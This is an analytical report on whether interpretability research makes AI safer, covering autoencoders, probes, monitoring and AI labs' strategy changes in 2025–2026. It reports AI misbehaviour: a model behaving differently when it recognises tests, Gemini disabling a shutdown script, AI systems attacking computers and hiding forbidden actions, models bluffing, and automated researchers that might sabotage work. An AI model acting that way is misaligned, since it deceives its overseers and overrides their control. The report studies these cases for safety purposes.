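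Autoencoders did better at finding things nobody was looking for. Researchers had used them to discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place, and to extract a hidden goal from a model trained to have one. Nanda and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are powerful for open-ended discovery, but that a researcher who already knows what to look for should collect examples and use a simpler method. The group moved effort away from autoencoders because the field had invested more in them than the results justified.

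The negative results count against some uses of interpretability but not others. A company that wants to block requests about biological weapons knows what it is looking for, so it needs a probe rather than a map of 30 million features. Amodei's main hope was to find faults that nobody had thought to test for. The results leave autoencoders a role in that search, but don't show that they are good enough at it.

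In November 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested an even simpler method that used single neurons in open models, without extra training or labelled examples. The neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Researchers had turned to autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated ideas, but in a companion piece Shone and Dunlap argue that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed. If they are right, researchers spent several years on an expensive solution to a problem that was smaller than they thought.

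### Can anyone understand a whole model?

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a broader attack in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that a large model may be too complex to reduce to an explanation a person could follow. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough to read would have to leave almost everything out. They thought AI researchers should work from the top down, looking for large-scale patterns in a model's activity, as meteorologists predict storms without following single molecules. They also pointed to a decade of interpretability methods that had attracted excitement and delivered little.

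Hendrycks had long held this view. In a comment on the DeepMind team's December post, he noted that he had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research priorities. He called the disappointment "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of deference to Olah in particular.

His argument is strongest against the code review of a whole model that Anthropic hoped for in 2023, and much weaker against interpretability in general. Persona vectors and probes are top-down methods of the kind he prefers, and Anthropic uses both. These methods could detect dangerous aims without explaining every part of a model, but only if such aims produce a distinct pattern inside it, and nobody has yet had a case that arose naturally to check.

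Neel Nanda's doubts carried particular weight because he leads DeepMind's interpretability team and used to work at Anthropic. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, also from May 2025, he argued that neither interpretability nor any other current approach was likely to detect deception very reliably before very powerful AI arrived. The tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, so finding no deception can't prove there is none. Nanda still wanted developers to use interpretability as one imperfect layer of defence among several. Later that year he told 80,000 Hours that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", as quoted in *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reported that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead".

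How much an extra layer of testing adds depends on which faults it catches. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 out of 100 flawed models, and a scan catches half of all flawed models. If the scan's misses are unrelated to the tests' misses, only 10 flawed models get through both. If the scan catches only models that the tests had already caught, all 20 get through and the scan adds nothing. The overall accuracy of a moderately good detector therefore doesn't show how much it adds. Developers need to know how well it performs on models that pass every other test.

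### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

By December 2025, DeepMind's team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and adopted what it called pragmatic interpretability. Under this approach, a researcher chooses a goal that would help prepare for very powerful AI, finds a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. The researcher normally drops an idea after two weeks of exploration with no sign of progress.

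The team's main example was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the change of strategy, that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Autoencoders offered no improvement, although researchers had worked on them for years in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts.

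This is some of the best evidence that interpretability benefits safety. Without interpretability, Anthropic might have believed the score of 0%. The 8% figure isn't the true rate either, since steering only partly removed the awareness and can have side effects. But knowing that the true rate may be well above zero will change a developer's decisions.

The same post gives a second example of a problem that didn't require interpretability. In one experiment, a model had to solve mathematics problems and accept being shut down partway through, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. To find out whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was resisting or confused, the DeepMind researchers read its written reasoning instead of examining its internals. The reasoning suggested that the model couldn't work out how to both finish the problems and comply with the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took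 priority, it complied every time.

Nanda and colleagues also think most facts researchers discover about current models won't help safety directly, because future models will be different. They see such discoveries as useful mainly for showing which methods work. But an engineer designing a model now can use these facts straight away, as the designers of H3 did. For this kind of finding, c comes early and s may never come. A better method for detecting deception, by contrast, can remain useful on new models and gives a designer fewer ideas.

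In the comments, Richard Ngo again defended curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody could have asked Newton for his theory of impact. Another commenter replied that curiosity had also driven most of the AI progress that people now worried about, so safety researchers who simply followed it could do net harm. Ngo answered that the first AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning took off when the field put this aside and optimised for measurable results.

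If Ngo is right, understanding has contributed little to capabilities, and c should stay small. The history of deep learning mostly supports him. But trial and error succeeded partly because researchers had so little understanding, so its success is weak evidence of what they would do with more. The commenter's worry is more plausible for research into how models learn in general than for the search for deception, which the pragmatic approach favours.

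A year after DeepMind's change of strategy, it was still uncertain whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Barez and colleagues address this question in their November 2026 survey, and say it isn't clear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly. The University of Oxford, where several of them work, reports their view that understanding models is not a solution to AI safety on its own. Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations by their accuracy, completeness and consistency, whether researchers can verify them by testing, and how easily people can understand them. An explanation could do well on all five criteria without making the model any safer, so a field that adopted them would still need to measure safety separately.

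### Replies from Anthropic

In November 2025, Hubinger, who by then worked at Anthropic, argued for continuing the research. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he wrote that he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" and that he would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person. But he was very worried about later models, because the hardest problems hadn't arrived yet. Nobody had needed to supervise a system much more intelligent than its supervisors, or to find out whether such a system behaved well for the right reasons. Hubinger counted interpretability among the research that could help with these problems, since it offers evidence about a model that doesn't depend on people's ability to judge its answers.

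On this view, interpretability's modest record so far is weak evidence against it, because even an excellent detector would find little if current models have few serious hidden aims. But that scarcity would also make it hard to show that a detector works. The argument supports continuing the research, but it gives little reason to expect a large s, because it would apply equally to a method that will never succeed.

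Amodei gave a similar defence in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that by looking inside a model, researchers could in principle work out what it would do in situations they can't test. He compared this to examining the mechanism of a watch that keeps perfect time today and seeing that it may break next month. Anthropic had also begun to use interpretability to audit new models and improve its safeguards. Hendrycks and Nanda mostly dispute whether researchers can predict untested behaviour in practice. Anthropic's researchers know what some of a model's features respond to, but they don't understand a model as fully as a watchmaker understands a watch.

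Amodei's timeline makes the most ambitious research look less attractive. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei expected AI as capable as all humans within two years. If he is right, a reliable scan that takes until 2030 or later will arrive after developers need it most, and tools that catch some problems now are worth more.

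Some of those tools have improved. The auditing exercise of March 2025 couldn't show how much interpretability had contributed, because the teams that succeeded also had the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since given AI auditors their natural language autoencoder and asked them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. These auditors did better than ones without the tool and could succeed even without the training data. That removes one of the main doubts about the earlier result, though researchers had again planted the flaw.

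Shone and Dunlap examined models from which other researchers had tried to remove dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and they used single neurons to help show how. Behavioural tests had missed this. A developer who relied on the model's failure to answer questions would have thought the weights safe to release, and an attacker might then have recovered the knowledge. The finding clearly benefits safety and has little obvious use for making models more capable.

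### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed direction. Its main project had been a long-term attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research that it expected to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continued basic research, now at several levels of detail, not just individual components.

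One reason was that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Besides the change Lindsey reported in Mythos 5.2, OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because two companies have observed the same trend, it is less likely to be an accident of how Anthropic trains Claude.

Another reason for the change was that AI systems had attacked real computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and Anthropic needed to explain why. The team had put a lot of work into investigating such incidents, including one during cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time or which details of its situation influenced it.

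Lindsey's third concern was that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model might learn to admit when it can't complete an impossible programming task but still bluff when it can't find a document. If researchers could see what a model had learned in training, they might be able to predict such failures before customers encountered them.

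The current work falls into three areas, each of which could also contribute to capabilities:

| Area of work | Possible safety benefit | Possible spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring reasoning that the model doesn't write down | Catching plans that transcripts don't reveal | Lets developers trust models with longer unsupervised tasks |
| Tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes | Fixing training so that the behaviour doesn't return | The same methods can explain why a model fails at useful tasks |
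| Basic science of how models think and generalise | Predicting how alignment training will turn out | Could show how to train any skill more efficiently |

For monitoring, the team needs ways to read concepts from the middle of a model's computation. One recent method is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one fixed translation from a layer's activity into readable concepts:

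$$\bar{J} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} J_n$$

The simple average gives every position the same weight, and some positions are so noisy that they spoil it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the positions into clusters with similar activity, average within each cluster, and combine the results with learned weights:

$$\bar{J}_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k} w_k\,\bar{J}_k$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The new version more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, such as "Texas" in Amodei's Dallas example. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code, so other developers can use it too. Anthropic regards white-box monitoring as too unreliable to be the main defence, but thinks it can already catch some things that other methods miss.

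The researchers trace the cause of a behaviour by changing parts of the model's situation, rerunning it many times from an important decision, and comparing its internal activity in each case. They have also made some early progress using AI agents to find model components involved in alignment problems. This area of research probably has the largest private spillover into capabilities. A developer who can trace a lie to a batch of training examples can use the same procedure to find out why a model gives up on long proofs, and nobody outside the company would know.

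The change also alters the size and likelihood of the benefit. Suppose that complete reverse-engineering would bring safety tools forward by 24 months but has a 5% chance of succeeding in time, and that the new work would bring them forward by 3 months with a 60% chance. The expected values of s are

$$0.05 \times 24 = 1.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.60 \times 3 = 1.8$$

months. These numbers are invented, and someone who gave reverse-engineering a 10% chance would reach the opposite conclusion. But they show why a team might choose the smaller prize when it expects very powerful AI soon. In 2023 Anthropic had valued interpretability chiefly as its best hope in the harder scenarios, where partial tools may not be enough. The new work is more likely to produce something useful, and less likely to produce the guarantee that those scenarios require.

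### The fate of the 2027 goal

In 2025 Amodei set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. If he meant the start of 2027, Anthropic had less than a month left when Lindsey announced the new priorities, and a method that isn't yet reliable enough to be a main defence doesn't meet the goal. If he meant the end of 2027, the goal is still possible. Lindsey's team hopes for results within 6 to 18 months, between June 2027 and June 2028, so only the earlier ones would arrive in time.

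The new priorities fit the goal better than the old ones did. Detecting most problems doesn't require a complete account of how a model works, and monitoring and investigating misbehaviour are more direct ways to find them. But the team has made the code review that Anthropic described in "Core Views" less likely, along with the guarantees it was supposed to provide.

Elsewhere, Anthropic has set goals that people can check. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety targets with dates, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one that the company completed early. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027, said it was moderately confident of success, and promised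 a report comparing the two sets of findings. It completed the work on 6 October, using an automated system that it had compared with bounties run between April and September.

A comparable target for interpretability would need a similar opponent, such as a group of auditors who see only the model's outputs. Anthropic could give a second group its interpretability tools, have both groups investigate the same flawed models, and publish how many flaws each found. The goal would be for the group with the tools to find a stated number of flaws that the other group missed. That is less inspiring than detecting "most model problems", but Anthropic could tell whether it had succeeded, and the result would be direct evidence about s.

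### From a freight train to a six-week delay

In April 2025 Amodei compared making companies slow down to stopping a freight train with a toe. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy later dropped commitments to slow or halt unilaterally if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk, according to Mowshowitz's list of Nathan Calvin's criticisms of the company. In October 2026 Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

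A month later he used that flexibility to slow down, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He still opposed a general pause, but he proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

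In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of 2 to 3 days. That is about 5% to 7% of the delay's length, which is plausible because other developers kept training and Anthropic continued its smaller experiments.

If a short delay to AI is beneficial, a short acceleration is harmful. This is this report's inference, not Amodei's, but it is hard to accept his reasons for pacing and reject it. It rules out the easiest defence of spillover, that AI is advancing so fast that a few days or weeks make no difference. Under the invented assumptions behind the three-day estimate for the induction heads paper, that paper alone would have cancelled the entire worldwide effect of a six-week delay by one leading company.

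The comparison isn't quite fair to Anthropic. The main purpose of the delay was to give the company six more weeks to prepare for its own next model, and it keeps those weeks even if a spillover speeds up its competitors. Extra time is also more useful when models are nearly dangerous, because researchers can learn more about dangerous AI from them than from a model built in 2022. It might therefore be sensible to accept some acceleration early in exchange for a delay later. This is close to Amodei's old argument that a company or country in the lead can use part of its lead to work on safety.

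Under the forecast, that exchange looks poor for a company acting alone. If a six-week pause gives the world 3 extra days, Anthropic would need to pause for about 14 weeks to make up for one week of worldwide acceleration. An agreement or law covering every leading developer would gain far more time, because the others would stop training too.

Pacing rules would also make spillover less harmful. Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days of research, and an interpretability finding cuts this to 114. Without a waiting period, the generation arrives 5% sooner. With a compulsory wait of 75 days, the total falls from 195 days to 189, only about 3% sooner. Safety researchers could also use the 75 days. Amodei's legislative proposal would therefore strengthen the case for interpretability, even though the reasoning behind it implies that every day of c matters.

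### When AI does the research

The wait before a new model helps build its successor matters because AI already does a lot of the research. According to Calvin's list, as Mowshowitz gives it, Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. The same ability can speed up safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to reduce, such as deception and sycophancy. Each one searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the model's scores on safety benchmarks and tried again.

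The best methods greatly reduced the failures, largely preserved the models' general ability, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. The comparison suggests that s could grow quickly for any failure a benchmark can measure. It doesn't show that people have nothing to add, because eight hours is a short time to develop a training method.

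Hidden aims are not that kind of failure, and speed alone won't close the gap between capabilities and safety tools. Return to the invented case in which dangerous capabilities would arrive in 36 months and the tools in 60, and suppose that AI starts to speed up both kinds of work:

| Speed of capabilities research | Speed of safety research | Capabilities arrive (month) | Tools ready (month) | Gap (months) |
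|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36 | 60 | 24 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 18 | 48 | 30 |

When AI progress and safety research both double in speed, the gap halves from 24 months to 12. The models at the end of the gap are still just as far beyond the dangerous level, because AI improves as much in those 12 months as it did in 24 before. In the last row, safety research speeds up less than AI does, so the gap lasts 30 months, and AI makes as much progress in that time as it would have made in 60 months at the old speed.

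AI agents could also change the effect of a published finding. H3 appeared nine months after Anthropic's paper on induction heads. Agents that can read every new interpretability paper and test each idea in a small model might need only days to build on a finding, and they would try many ideas that human engineers would overlook. That increases the chance that some finding has a large c. But agents that good would probably have made many of the same discoveries anyway, which reduces both the harm and the benefit attributable to any one paper.

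Interpretability could also affect how much research people hand over to AI. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that people find hard to judge, because mistakes or sabotage would go unnoticed. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity might catch some of these problems, which could let developers safely delegate the difficult parts of alignment research, where s has the most room to grow. The same monitor would also let them delegate more capabilities research. Anthropic could favour safety by giving safety projects the first use of each new model. Its 14-day wait before capabilities research allows this, but the head start is short.
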